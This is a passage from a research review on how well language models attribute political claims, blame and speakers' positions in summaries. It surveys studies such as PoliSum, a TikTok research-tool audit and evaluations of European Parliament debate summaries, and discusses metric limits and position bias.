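Individual scores can be badly wrong. One issue concerned the testimony of William Barr, Donald Trump's attorney general, about his handling of Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Llama 3.0 70B wrote that the left believes Barr deliberately misled the public to protect Trump, and wants Congress to hold Trump accountable. It wrote that the right believes Barr acted appropriately and Democrats were attacking him unfairly. Deas and McKeown found no noticeable error in either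 summary, but AlignScore gave the left's summary 0.8 and the right's 94.4.

They chose this pair to make a point, so it can't show how often such failures happen, though they report similar cases throughout the collection. The failure is also compatible with AlignScore's later good results in Ri and colleagues' validation test, because a metric can rank most summaries in roughly the right order and still fail completely on some of them. Averaging over hundreds of issues removes much of the random error, but not a consistent bias toward one side. AlignScore was higher for the right's summaries for every model in the mixed setting. For GPT-4o, it was ten points higher even when the model read only one side's texts, a gap that swaps can't explain. Deas and McKeown suspect that the metric itself is politically biased.

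The other faithfulness metric, SummaC, deserves no weight here. It scored every model between 23 and 30, and it scored Vicuna 7B highest, although that model lost the most from mixing according to AlignScore. In the later validation test, SummaC's scores had no relation to the true ones.

### What human readers thought

Deas and McKeown also had six political science undergraduates compare summaries with the passages and rate how well they matched on stance, target, intensity, consensus and reasoning. A rating of 1 meant that the summary matched none of the passages, 2 a couple, 3 most and 4 all of them. Two students rated each of 40 left and 40 right summaries for each of three models and for the editors' sentences.

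| Summary written by | Stance | Target | Intensity | Consensus | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Flip Side's editors | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the human editors on every measure, but this overstates its advantage because its summaries were twice as long and had more room for reasons. The editors probably scored low on reasoning because their 20-token sentences often gave no reason. The stance column is the most informative here, since a summary that attributed the right's position to the left should score 1. Mistral's mean of 2.4 suggests that its summaries made this mistake, or came close, fairly often. GPT-4o's mean of 3.2 makes frequent mistakes of this kind unlikely, but it could still have made some. If one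 summary in ten had scored 1 and the rest had averaged 3.4, the mean would be about the same.

Five of the six students who rated the summaries described themselves as liberal to some degree, and one as moderate. Their ratings did not differ significantly between left and right summaries, and they judged against texts in front of them rather than from memory. Even so, conservative readers might have caught distortions of the right's views that these raters missed.

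The students' ratings give a second reason to distrust the automatic scores. Across the five dimensions, the strongest rank correlation with the ratings was 0.20 for AlignScore and 0.08 for SummaC, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Deas and McKeown also designed their own automatic measures of stance, target and intensity. These put the three models in roughly the right order but were almost useless for comparing individual summaries.

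### Whose words the models used

Deas and McKeown tested whether models can tell the sides apart without using the faithfulness metrics. For each issue, they used two passages from the left and two from the right, and measured what share of a summary's words came from each side. A model that can tell the sides apart should take more of its words from the side it is summarising.

Most of the models, including GPT-4o and the larger Llamas, used more words from the passages on the side the instruction named. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral drew about equally on both sides, whichever one was named. BART used more words from the right-leaning passages in both cases, which may be due as much to its two-word clue as to a political leaning. Mistral also had a large loss from mixing and a low rating for stance, so three separate measures point to the same weakness. GPT-4o largely lacks that weakness on all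 three.

Word overlap is only a proxy for correct attribution. Both sides write about the same people and events, so a summary can share some words with the wrong side without misattributing a claim. A summary can also take 90% of its words from the correct side and use the rest to make one claim that belongs to the other.

The paper's sample summaries include errors of this kind. In one about Ron DeSantis's failed campaign for the 2024 Republican nomination, Mixtral wrote that the left sees him as a weak candidate who lost "support from both moderates and evangelicals". Deas and McKeown marked that phrase as coming from right-leaning passages. The error is mild, since many people on the left would have said the same.

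A worse summary, by Mistral, concerned disclosures by Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI, about the bureau's investigation of Trump. Mistral began its summary of the right's view plausibly, with the complaint that the investigation was political. It then added that some politicians, including the Republican congressman Devin Nunes, had known about the investigation yet helped the White House to "push a conspiracy theory". That is almost certainly the left's accusation against Nunes. Mixtral's summary of the left's view includes a similar accusation, that Nunes and other Republican leaders overlooked the FBI's concerns and defended Trump.

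In Mistral's summaries, both sides also argue, in nearly the same words, that Black deaths from Covid-19 point to the nation's failures in serving Black communities for decades. The summary of the right adds that this should not be the focus of the immediate response. Both summaries probably drew on the same passage. If a conservative columnist wrote it, as the added qualification suggests, Mistral presented the columnist's concession as the left's main argument.

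GPT-4o's summaries of the same three issues contain no such obvious slip. Deas and McKeown read a selection of outputs from GPT-4o, Mixtral and Mistral, including a set on the 2020 census, and found that the models appeared to attend to the correct side. They criticised the models for relying on a few passages instead of combining all of them. On Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, for instance, all three models built the right's summary around the same point, that Republicans had broken no norms.

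The evidence supports the claim that all models struggle, in the sense of mixing up the sides, only for the small models of 2023 and 2024 and their predecessors. For GPT-4o and the 70B Llamas, it supports a weaker claim, that their summaries cover only part of what a side's columnists say and that the automatic metrics can't establish how faithful those summaries are.

### Order, length and emotional language

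Deas and McKeown found that every model took significantly more words from the first passage than from later ones, with an almost steady decline down the list. The decline was steepest for Mistral and flattest for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, though even those two drew on the passages less evenly than the human editors did.

A capable model that relies on the first passage will probably leave out the columnist whose passage comes last. A model that can't tell the sides apart might swap their arguments. In half the runs the first passage came from the wrong side, so a model that relied on it would report the wrong side's argument. The published scores average over both starting sides, which makes the comparison between models fairer but hides any such effect.

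Passage length mattered less. Models took slightly more from long passages than from short ones, even when Deas and McKeown counted only words that appeared in a single passage. Models drew less on passages with very many or very few agitated words, and the editors did the same to a lesser extent. Deas and McKeown had predicted that models would favour passages full of such words. A summary may therefore take little from an angry column, and could make a side sound calmer than its commentators are.

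These results concern which passages a model uses, not whether it reports them accurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) studied accuracy in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using models of the same generation, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then compared the support scores by the document's position. On four of six datasets, including one of news stories, support was strongest for documents at the beginning and end and weaker for those in the middle.

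Wan and colleagues then reordered the documents for GPT-4o, placing the most important ones first, in the middle or last. For news, the order hardly changed the faithfulness score (90.0, 89.0 and 90.6). For sets of scientific papers, the middle position lowered the score more, to 62.1 compared with 67.6 for the first position. With 100 documents, GPT-4o scored far higher when the important ones came last (84.6) than when they came first (62.7), apparently because it gives more weight to the end of very long inputs.

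The sets of scientific papers averaged about 800 words, slightly less than a PoliSum issue, so models may also report PoliSum's middle passages less accurately. However, this method can't detect when a model attributes a claim to the wrong side, because it would count the claim as supported if either side's texts supported it.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles on abortion and asked for a neutral overview. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, and was tested in all six possible orders. The overview was closer to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore. The effect was modest, with position explaining between 4% and 7% of the variation in the scores, and it was not significant when measured by ROUGE-L or SummaC.

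The order of the source texts may affect newer models less. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a test of political slant in news summaries, presented the articles in random order, which spreads any order effect evenly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise up to 1,000 public comments at a time, and found no consistent tendency to represent earlier or later comments better. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the one document, out of 20, that contained the answer to a question. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 points for a very small model. Finding one answer is easier than summarising one side's views, but these results give some reason to expect that current models would use PoliSum's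 passages more evenly than GPT-4o did.

### Counting unsupported points

Ri and colleagues came closest to counting errors directly when they later used PoliSum to compare ways of generating summaries. Their basic method was to give Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, a plain instruction. Four political science students listed the key points in each summary and checked which ones appeared in the intended side's passages. They produced 75 annotations for each method.

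With the plain instruction, the average summary contained 1.34 key points that the passages supported and 0.77 that they did not, and it left out another 3.06. By these averages, about 36% of the points in the summaries had no support from the side they were meant to represent. The students agreed well on what the summaries' key points were, with an overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is better evidence of a real problem than the AlignScores, because people did the checking. It still gives only an upper limit on swaps, 36% for this model, because the unsupported points also include inventions and garbled claims. Ri and colleagues also labelled the two sets of passages "Left" and "Right" in the prompt, so the model did not have to sort them, and some of the errors may have nothing to do with confusing the two sides. They do not report how many of the unsupported points appear in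 the other side's passages, though checking 75 one-sentence summaries would not be a large job.

No one appears to have published PoliSum results for any model newer than Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024, and the test does not seem to have been widely adopted. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), in *AutoJourn*, describe a system that summarises opposing views in Reddit discussions, and write that no established benchmark exists for multi-perspective summaries that preserve each side's stance. They used an LLM judge for a qualitative check and reported fluency scores from Grammarly, a writing assistant, but fluency scores don't measure whether a summary attributes claims to the correct side.

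Newer models would very probably be better than GPT-4o at recognising left-leaning passages, which it already did well. They are less certain to leave out the other side's arguments. Kim and Kim asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for one kind of explanation without giving them any documents, and all scored lower overall than an answer listing every explanation would have. PoliSum limits summaries to one sentence, which leaves little room for the other side's arguments, but people usually ask chatbots for longer summaries.

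## What happens to claims about motives and blame?

Much political argument consists of one side blaming the other or making claims about its motives. In the worst apparent swap of sides in the PoliSum summaries, Mistral 7B wrote that the right accuses the Republican congressman Devin Nunes of helping to spread a conspiracy theory. No published study seems to count claims about motives and blame separately, so it is unknown whether models attribute them to the wrong side more often than other claims. There are reasons to suspect that they do, and several studies show how models handle accusations and opinions more generally.

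### Two names in one sentence

An accusation names both a holder and a target, usually the two sides that the summary has to keep apart, whereas a claim such as "The left argues that streaming pays writers too little" names only a holder. If a summary swaps the holder and target of an accusation, the sentence is still grammatical and often believable. For example, "Democrats blame Republicans for the shutdown" and "Republicans blame Democrats for the shutdown" contain exactly the same words, so word overlap cannot distinguish them.

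Liang, Nicol and Zhang (2019), in *Who Blames Whom in a Crisis?*, treated blame as a tie from one party to another. They collected 998 American newspaper articles on the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 and recorded who blamed whom in each. One Wall Street Journal article mentions eight people and groups, any of which could blame the other seven, and it contains six of the 56 possible ties. The article reports that many Americans resent Wall Street's greed, but two of the people it quotes also blame ordinary borrowers. A summary saying that the public blames Wall Street would get one tie right and omit the others.

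Liang and colleagues then trained small neural networks, now obsolete, to find these ties. One learned who tends to blame whom from the names alone, while another used the article's text with the names masked. The names-only network did better on people and groups that had appeared in the training articles, with an F1 score of 71.0 against 63.1. Political blame is predictable enough that a system can do fairly well without the article's text.

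The same information about who usually blames whom can also cause errors. In a 2010 article, Barack Obama attributed the crisis to a "failure of responsibility" both on Wall Street and in Washington. The network that used only the text correctly classified Washington as not blaming Wall Street. A third network, which used both text and names, gave a probability of 0.88 that Washington was blaming Wall Street. Current language models contain far more information about who usually blames whom. It probably helps them with most accusations, and is most likely to cause errors when people blame their own side.

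### The census example

One PoliSum issue concerns the Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The administration said the answers would help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to The Flip Side's editors, the left argues that new evidence "makes clear the GOP's true motives" (the GOP is the Republican Party).

A column that makes this argument often mentions the official reason too, to reject it. A checker or summariser that looks only for a stated motive could pick up either the official reason or the columnist's.

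The three model summaries that Deas and McKeown print for this issue all attribute the criticism to the left and name the Trump administration as its target, but they differ on the motive. In Mistral's summary, the real goal is to "rig a constitutional mandate". In Mixtral's, it is a power grab meant to benefit Republicans and non-Hispanic white people, with an undercount of millions as a possible result. In GPT-4o's, the plan was "aimed at disenfranchising minority voters". A summary can credit the correct side and still turn a charge of causing harm into a charge of intending it. The left's columnists may well have made both charges here.

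The table shows how the claim could go wrong. The sentences are simplified and invented for illustration.

| Version | Sentence | Result of searching each side's texts for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The left argues that the Republicans' real motive for the citizenship question is partisan gain. | The left's texts support it. |
| Attribution loss | The Republicans' real motive for the citizenship question is partisan gain. | The left's texts support it, so it passes. |
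| Swap | The right argues that the Republicans' real motive for the citizenship question is partisan gain. | Only the left's texts support it. |
| Holder and target exchanged | The right argues that the Democrats' real motive for opposing the citizenship question is partisan gain. | It is an invention unless a columnist on the right makes this charge. |

Readers would probably notice the swap, because parties rarely accuse themselves of bad faith. But readers would have little reason to doubt the last sentence, since each side regularly says such things about the other.

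Searching each side's texts does not catch attribution loss, because the search ignores the phrase that names the side. Someone also has to check whether the summary says who makes the claim. The loss matters more for motives than for many other claims. If a summary drops "the left argues", readers can still look up the claim about streaming pay, but the sentence about the census presents what other people were thinking as fact.

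PoliSum provides little evidence about this error, because the instructions required every summary to begin with "The left" or "The right". A summary in that format can still present a side's claim as fact. "The left condemns the Republicans' attempt to rig the census" attributes the condemnation to the left, but treats the attempt as fact. Llama 3.0 70B did something similar but milder when it summarised the right's view of William Barr's testimony. It properly attributed a claim about motive, writing that the right believes Democrats are attacking Barr "for not spinning the report in their favor". But it then referred to "the fact that" Robert Mueller's report did not find collusion, although many Democrats disputed that reading.

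### From a senator's opinion to a fact

The best evidence of attribution loss comes from *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of journalists' research tools. The researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked each of three tools five questions, ranging from a broad one about the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow one about the arguments in a single court case, point by point, with testimony and page numbers.

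They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence for content the documents did not support.

| Tool | Tested | Responses | Responses with an error | Errors per faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | August 2025 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
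| NotebookLM | July 2025 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section gives the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini the other way round, as 6 of 15 and 4 of 10. The table follows the paper's description of its method, which fits the other figures better. Those counts imply 36 errors in total, so the five most serious would make up 14%, as the paper reports. The reversed counts imply 31 errors, of which five would be 16%.

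Invented people and wrong numbers were rare. Most errors were confident interpretations that the documents did not support, such as claims about a document's purpose, its audience or a speaker's intentions. The tools also reported opinions without saying who held them. They turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and presented concerns that a news article had quoted from a source as their own. Sometimes a tool hinted at attribution with a phrase like "is seen as" but did not say who saw it that way.

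In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT invented a motive. It presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, but the document it cited did not contain this claim. If that sentence appeared in a summary of the dispute, readers would see a reason for the lawmakers' actions and no sign that anyone might disagree with it.

The study shows that these errors happen in tools people use, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. Two more faulty responses would have doubled NotebookLM's rate. The study covers one topic, and Hagar and colleagues describe the findings as directional. They do not report how many of the errors were lost attributions, because the classification they used had no category for them and nearly everything went under "miscellaneous". Some cases are also a matter of judgement. If a user asks for the arguments in favour of a ban, a list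 of unattributed claims under that heading is less misleading than the same claims in a general overview.

The questions did not cover the views of the left and the right, so the error rates do not directly measure how often the tools attribute one party's claims to the other. The tools are also more than a year old, and OpenAI and Google, which made them, have since released stronger models.

### Blame that moves while the holder stays the same

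A summary can attribute every accusation to the correct side and still name only one side's target. For example, it might say, "The left argues that Republican leaders sabotaged the budget talks. The right argues that the talks collapsed." If the right's columnists blamed the Democrats for the collapse, the summary has kept the left's accusation but omitted whom the right blamed.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 ways a text can favour one side while appearing objective. Their category for agency and causality includes the passive voice ("Mistakes were made" instead of "The CEO made mistakes") and nouns in place of verbs ("The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it"). Another technique is to blame an opponent's failures on personal flaws and an ally's failures on circumstances. A writer can also imply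 blame by mentioning two events in sequence, as if the first had caused the second.

Some techniques in their other categories affect how clearly a text identifies who holds a view. "Critics say" leaves the reader to guess who the critics are. The verb also matters, since "noted" suggests a statement is true and "alleged" suggests it may not be. In the census summaries, GPT-4o's "views" and Mixtral's "perceives" sound slightly more subjective than the editors' "argues". The difference would matter if a model regularly used one kind of verb for the left and another for the right.

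Wording of this kind affects readers even when every statement is true. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that different descriptions of the same violence change whom readers blame. The study used GPT-3 and another early model to rewrite sentences about femicides to change how responsible the perpetrator seemed.

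To measure political asymmetry, Phan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of opposing topics, like gun control and Second Amendment rights. They gave models the same one-sided request about both topics in a pair, such as to argue that the topic is wrong or to say how good it is. Each model produced 1,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the wording of each pair showed no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, using the list of techniques as a guide. The result is a percentage, which is higher when a model treats the two topics more evenly.

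The commercial models scored between 25.2% (Grok 4.3) and 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast). GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%. When Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat paired topics alike, its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Newer models have replaced most of these.

One example shows how blame can shift. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 blamed the religion itself, along with its authorities and teachings, but when asked to criticise Islam, it mostly blamed extremist movements, certain governments and patriarchal interpretations of religious texts.

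These scores are weak evidence about summaries. The models had no source texts, and the requests invited them to take a side. The scores combine all the techniques, so they do not show how often a model used the passive voice or blamed circumstances. Some pairs are also poor matches (one sets empathy against logic), so a fair writer might well describe the two items differently.

Summaries also need a different standard, because partisan columnists often blame their opponents' failures on character and their own side's failures on bad luck, and an accurate summary of each side should show that. The model makes an error only if its wording assigns blame differently from the source texts. A score that compares two responses with each other cannot detect that error.

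The same distinction applies to accounts of wars. *Suffering Without Perpetrators* (Startari, 2026) argues that AI-written accounts of conflicts describe civilian suffering but leave out those responsible, for example by changing "X bombed a residential area" to "a residential area was hit". Startari proposes an index to measure this loss of information. The examples illustrate the idea clearly but don't show how often models write this way. A researcher applying the index would also need to check whether the source named the attacker, since "was hit" is accurate when nobody knows who fired.

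### Softer accusations and added interpretations

Two studies of news summaries come closer to measuring what happens to blame, and at first sight they disagree.

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, examined whether summaries keep an article's morally charged words. One article quotes environmental groups fiercely condemning an American climate plan. A summary could reduce this to "The NGOs criticized the US plan", which keeps who criticized what but loses the strength of the accusation.

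Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 summarised 60 articles in up to 200 words each. With a plain instruction, the summaries kept between five and six of the words that human annotators had marked as morally charged. The articles in the full collection contain about 24 such words each. A summary has to drop some of them, so the loss is not in itself an error. When the models were given a list of the marked words and told to preserve them, they kept about ten.

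Readers noticed only a small difference in how well Llama's summaries preserved the charged passages. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were 3.15 with the plain instruction and 3.33 with the list. Liscio and colleagues also warn that a model with such an instruction may add moral judgements to neutral parts of an article. They did not test whether the summaries still attributed charged words to the people who said them. A summary that kept "rig" but dropped "the left argues" would score well on their word count, but would mislead readers more than a summary that left out the charged language.

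Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, found that larger models often add interpretation. They studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, most of them old, with GPT-4 and early Claude models among the strongest. They used a vote among three OpenAI models to decide whether each summary was "framed", meaning it steered the reader towards one interpretation, and then adjusted the results using 320 expert-labelled summaries. About 53% of the human-written summaries of political news counted as framed, and nearly all the more capable models had a higher rate.

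Their definition of framing includes saying who is responsible for something, but the label is only yes or no. A summary could count as framed because it stated as fact that a minister was to blame, or because it accurately reported that the opposition blamed the minister. So the result can't show that models blame people more often than human editors do, let alone that they blame the wrong people.

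The two studies' findings are compatible, because a model can weaken the accusations that people in the article make and also add its own interpretation. The TikTok study found both unsupported interpretations and opinions attributed to no one, but the three studies used different models and texts, so the connection is only plausible.

### What a general error rate can show

Unless accusations are counted separately, an overall error rate sets only wide limits on their error rate. If a share *r* of all the claims in a set of summaries is wrong, and a share *m* of all the claims are accusations, then at most *r* ÷ *m* of the accusations are wrong. In Ri and colleagues' test, about 36% of the points in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries had no support from the intended side. If half of all the points were accusations, anywhere from 0% to 72% of the accusations could lack that support.

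Accusations are hard to count because a sentence can be negative without blaming anyone. *Blaming Across the Aisle* (Jensen, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) studied speeches in the Danish parliament and defined blame as a negative statement that also identifies who or what caused the problem. Two people applied this definition to 500 sentences and agreed on 85% of them. Among the sentences they agreed on, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small general-purpose model, found only 42% of those that contained blame, though every sentence it flagged did contain blame. A classifier built for the task found 79%, and 72% of the sentences it flagged contained blame. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), an analysis of headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, also reports that its language model missed blame. A study that used such a detector on articles and summaries might conclude that an accusation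 was absent when the detector had missed it.

The Danish results may also complicate comparisons of left and right, because opposition parties blame more than governing ones. In Jensen and colleagues' statistical model, being in government lowers the rate of blame by about 38% for left-wing parties and 31% for right-wing ones. If American commentators behave similarly, the side out of power will make more of the accusations in a set of articles. A language model that handles accusations badly would then misrepresent that side more often, even if it treated both sides alike.

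Other researchers have built parts of what a proper count would need. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score American news programmes for the blame directed at each party. Scoring an article and its summary in the same way would show whether blame had moved from one target to the other, but not who was blaming them. For that, a researcher could record ties as Liang and colleagues did and look for any that the summary had reversed or left without a holder. A UCLA project on language models and public perceptions of antisemitism and islamophobia plans to examine how model summaries change the framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine.

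*Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models the same invented attack twice, with the aggressor and the victim swapped, and asks them to rate how severely it violates international law. A similar test could swap the parties in an invented political article and ask for a summary of each version. If both summaries had the same party accusing the other, the model would be relying on its expectations about who blames whom rather than on the article.

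## Are positions credited to the right speaker in debate summaries?

In tests on opinion articles, someone has to decide which side each article belongs to. A parliament's official record removes that step because it names the speaker of every sentence. If a summary says that a member opposed a tax, anyone can check the speech. But the record does not show whether the member spoke for the whole party, so a summary can state one Green member's view accurately and still misattribute it by writing "the Greens argue".

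### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

Cunningham and colleagues tested summaries of plenary debates in the European Parliament, which has 24 official languages. They had a model summarise each debate as a whole. For each speaker, they then extracted whatever the summary attributed to that person, including issues raised, positions, arguments and proposals, and compared it with what the speaker originally said.

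They don't simply score the whole summary, because that could miss a swap of speakers. Suppose the correct summary reads, "Berg supports the tax because it will cut emissions. Costa opposes it because it will raise prices." Swapping the two names would barely lower the whole summary's ROUGE or BERTScore, as with the swapped sentence about the Hollywood strike. The reconstruction would reveal the swap, because Berg's part would contain Costa's argument.

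The method also uses BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with the speech, so if a summary said Berg opposed the tax when he supported it, but kept everything else, the reconstruction would still score as similar to Berg's speech. The method is better at detecting content credited to the wrong speaker than at detecting when a summary reverses a speaker's position.

The test also separates two kinds of failure. Recall measures how much of a speech reaches the summary under the speaker's name, and precision measures how much of the material under that name is supported by the speech. Low recall usually means omission. Low precision may mean that the model misattributed a claim or invented it, and the test can't distinguish the two because it doesn't check unsupported claims against the other speeches.

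### Speakers in the middle of the debate

The study has two versions. The earlier one tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Mistral and Phi-4. The current one tests five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. All of these models are now at least a year old. In both versions, how well a summary represented a speaker depended heavily on when that person spoke.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried summarising in stages, which they call hierarchical summarisation. The model first summarises each speech using a template with a headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and two or three quotations. In the simpler form, it then writes the debate summary from these speech summaries. In the longer form, it writes one summary each of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, then merges the four.

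The earlier version gives the coefficients of the curve fitted to each model's scores, and the values below are calculated from them. The scores combine precision and recall, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the claims are correct. A speaker the summary ignores gets a score of about zero.

| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
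| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | In stages | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | One step | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | In stages | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | One step | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | In stages | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | One step | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 | In stages | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

These fitted values show the shape of the curve better than its height. Mistral's actual average with the one-step method was 0.07, lower than any of its fitted values. Mistral and Phi-4 also left out many speakers from the middle of the debate when using that method.

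Working in stages made all four models treat speakers more equally, but it did not always help the speakers who had scored badly. With Claude, the first speaker's score fell, the middle speaker's did not improve, and the average fell slightly, from 0.239 to 0.230. With Mistral, the average doubled to 0.14. The earlier version may also overstate how well the staged method works, because it compared each reconstruction with a structured summary of the speech, and the staged method builds its debate summaries from similar notes. The current version compares reconstructions with the speeches themselves and still finds that working in stages reduces the effect of speaking order.

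Other researchers had found that summarising in stages helped with scientific papers but did harm everywhere else. Cunningham and colleagues think it worked here because their template follows the substance of a debate instead of cutting the text into arbitrary chunks. That is plausible, but the experiments described here can't confirm it because they don't include a comparison with arbitrary chunks.

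A simpler remedy is to tell the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such prompts don't affect the biases. In the earlier version, the instruction didn't help the two small models, and with Claude it mainly helped the first speakers. GPT-4.1 looks like a partial exception. Its average rose from 0.250 to 0.313, and its fitted score for the middle speaker rose from 0.20 to 0.29, although the last speaker's score was still lower, at 0.22.

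These points mostly concern omission. A summary that skips the middle of a debate gives readers an incomplete account of who said what, but not necessarily a false one.

### Language and party

Members who spoke languages with less training data fared worse than English speakers. To test whether translation was the cause, Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarise each debate in English twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the Parliament's official English translation. The gap appeared in both sets of summaries.

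It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the models. The Parliament's translators often work through a third language, which may lose details. The comparison also relies on a multilingual language model that may be weaker in the same languages, and the data contain few speeches in them. Speaking order mattered more than language. For speeches in the middle of a debate, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did so badly in every language that no language gap was detectable. The Claude models showed a clear gap, and working in stages mostly did not close it.

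After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that all the Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 did too, but only when it summarised in stages. When it summarised in one step, it left out too many speakers for any party difference to show. In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented The Left best and Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, notably worse.

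The two versions seem to cover different parliaments. Identity and Democracy was formed in 2019, whereas the current version uses PPE-DE, the name of the main centre-right group until 2009. If so, the left's advantage appears in two sets of debates more than a decade apart, which makes it less likely to be a chance result of a few speeches.

The political tilt in these summaries appears to be mainly in recall. More of what left-of-centre members said was included under their names than of what members on the right said. There was much less evidence that the models attributed false content to members on the right.

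Precision is a less reliable measure here than it seems. When a summary doesn't mention a speaker, Cunningham and colleagues give that speaker a precision of 1, since nothing false appears under the name. This is reasonable for one speaker, but it distorts averages. Suppose a summary ignores four of ten members of one party and one of ten members of another, and everyone it does mention has a precision of 0.5. The first party then averages 0.70 and the second 0.55. The first party appears to be reported more accurately only because the summary ignores more of its members, so misattribution among the rest could go unnoticed. Leaving ignored speakers out of the average would give a fairer comparison.

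The cause of the left's advantage is also unknown. The party comparison does not adjust for language, and parties differ in the countries their members come from. Members on the left may also make more concrete proposals, which would fit the template better. Cunningham and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### When opposition disappears

Omission can still lead to false attribution if it makes a divided chamber look united. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tested for this using the proposals under debate instead of the speakers. They used a model to decide which sentences support or attack each numbered provision of a resolution, directly or through other arguments. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument with 0.2. Support raises a provision's strength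 towards 1, and attacks lower it towards 0.

Two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.2, combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. If one argument with a strength of 0.2 attacks the provision, support exceeds attack by 0.16, and the provision's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. Comparing this result for the transcript and for a summary shows whether the summary has changed the balance.

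They applied it to summaries of two debates, written by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. One provision asked the Commission and member states to continue a programme called Better Regulation. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary contained three supporting arguments and one attack, while Sonnet's contained five supporting arguments and six attacks. BERTScores barely differed between the two models, ranging from 0.82 to 0.84 across all four summaries.

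One of Haiku's supporting sentences reads, "The consensus seemed to be that Europe must invest in education, research, innovation". According to Sonnet's summary of the same debate, Godfrey Bloom argued that money spent by politicians is nearly always wasted, so he is unlikely to have been part of any such consensus. By crediting the view to everyone, Haiku also credits it to Bloom without naming him. A test that extracts content by speaker name would probably miss this.

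The paper's headline measure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. It counts the provisions whose balance stays on the same side of 0.5, and only 19% to 53% did, depending on the summary. Many provisions were almost exactly balanced in the debate, so a shift from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a failure, just as a shift to 0.89 does. A more informative measure allows a difference of 0.1. By that measure, Sonnet preserved the strength of 52% of the provisions in one debate and 40% in the other, while Haiku preserved 30% and 0%.

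Even these figures are rough, because the model that sorted the arguments matched the human labels for only 68% of pairs in a separate test, and the human annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues present the two debates, held between 2006 and 2008, as a proof of concept.

### Swapped speakers in everyday conversation

*DIAL-SUMMER* counts speaker misattribution and other errors in summaries of ordinary conversations. In one example, a person discussing a recipe with an AI assistant says it sounds very yummy, but the summary attributes the remark to the assistant.

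The data are 192 conversations between a person and an assistant, each with a summary by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024. Two annotators checked every summary for each kind of error. They found that 24% of the summaries had at least one error from a category that includes both speaker misattribution and putting the turns in the wrong order. Speaker misattribution therefore affected at most 24% of the summaries, and probably fewer.

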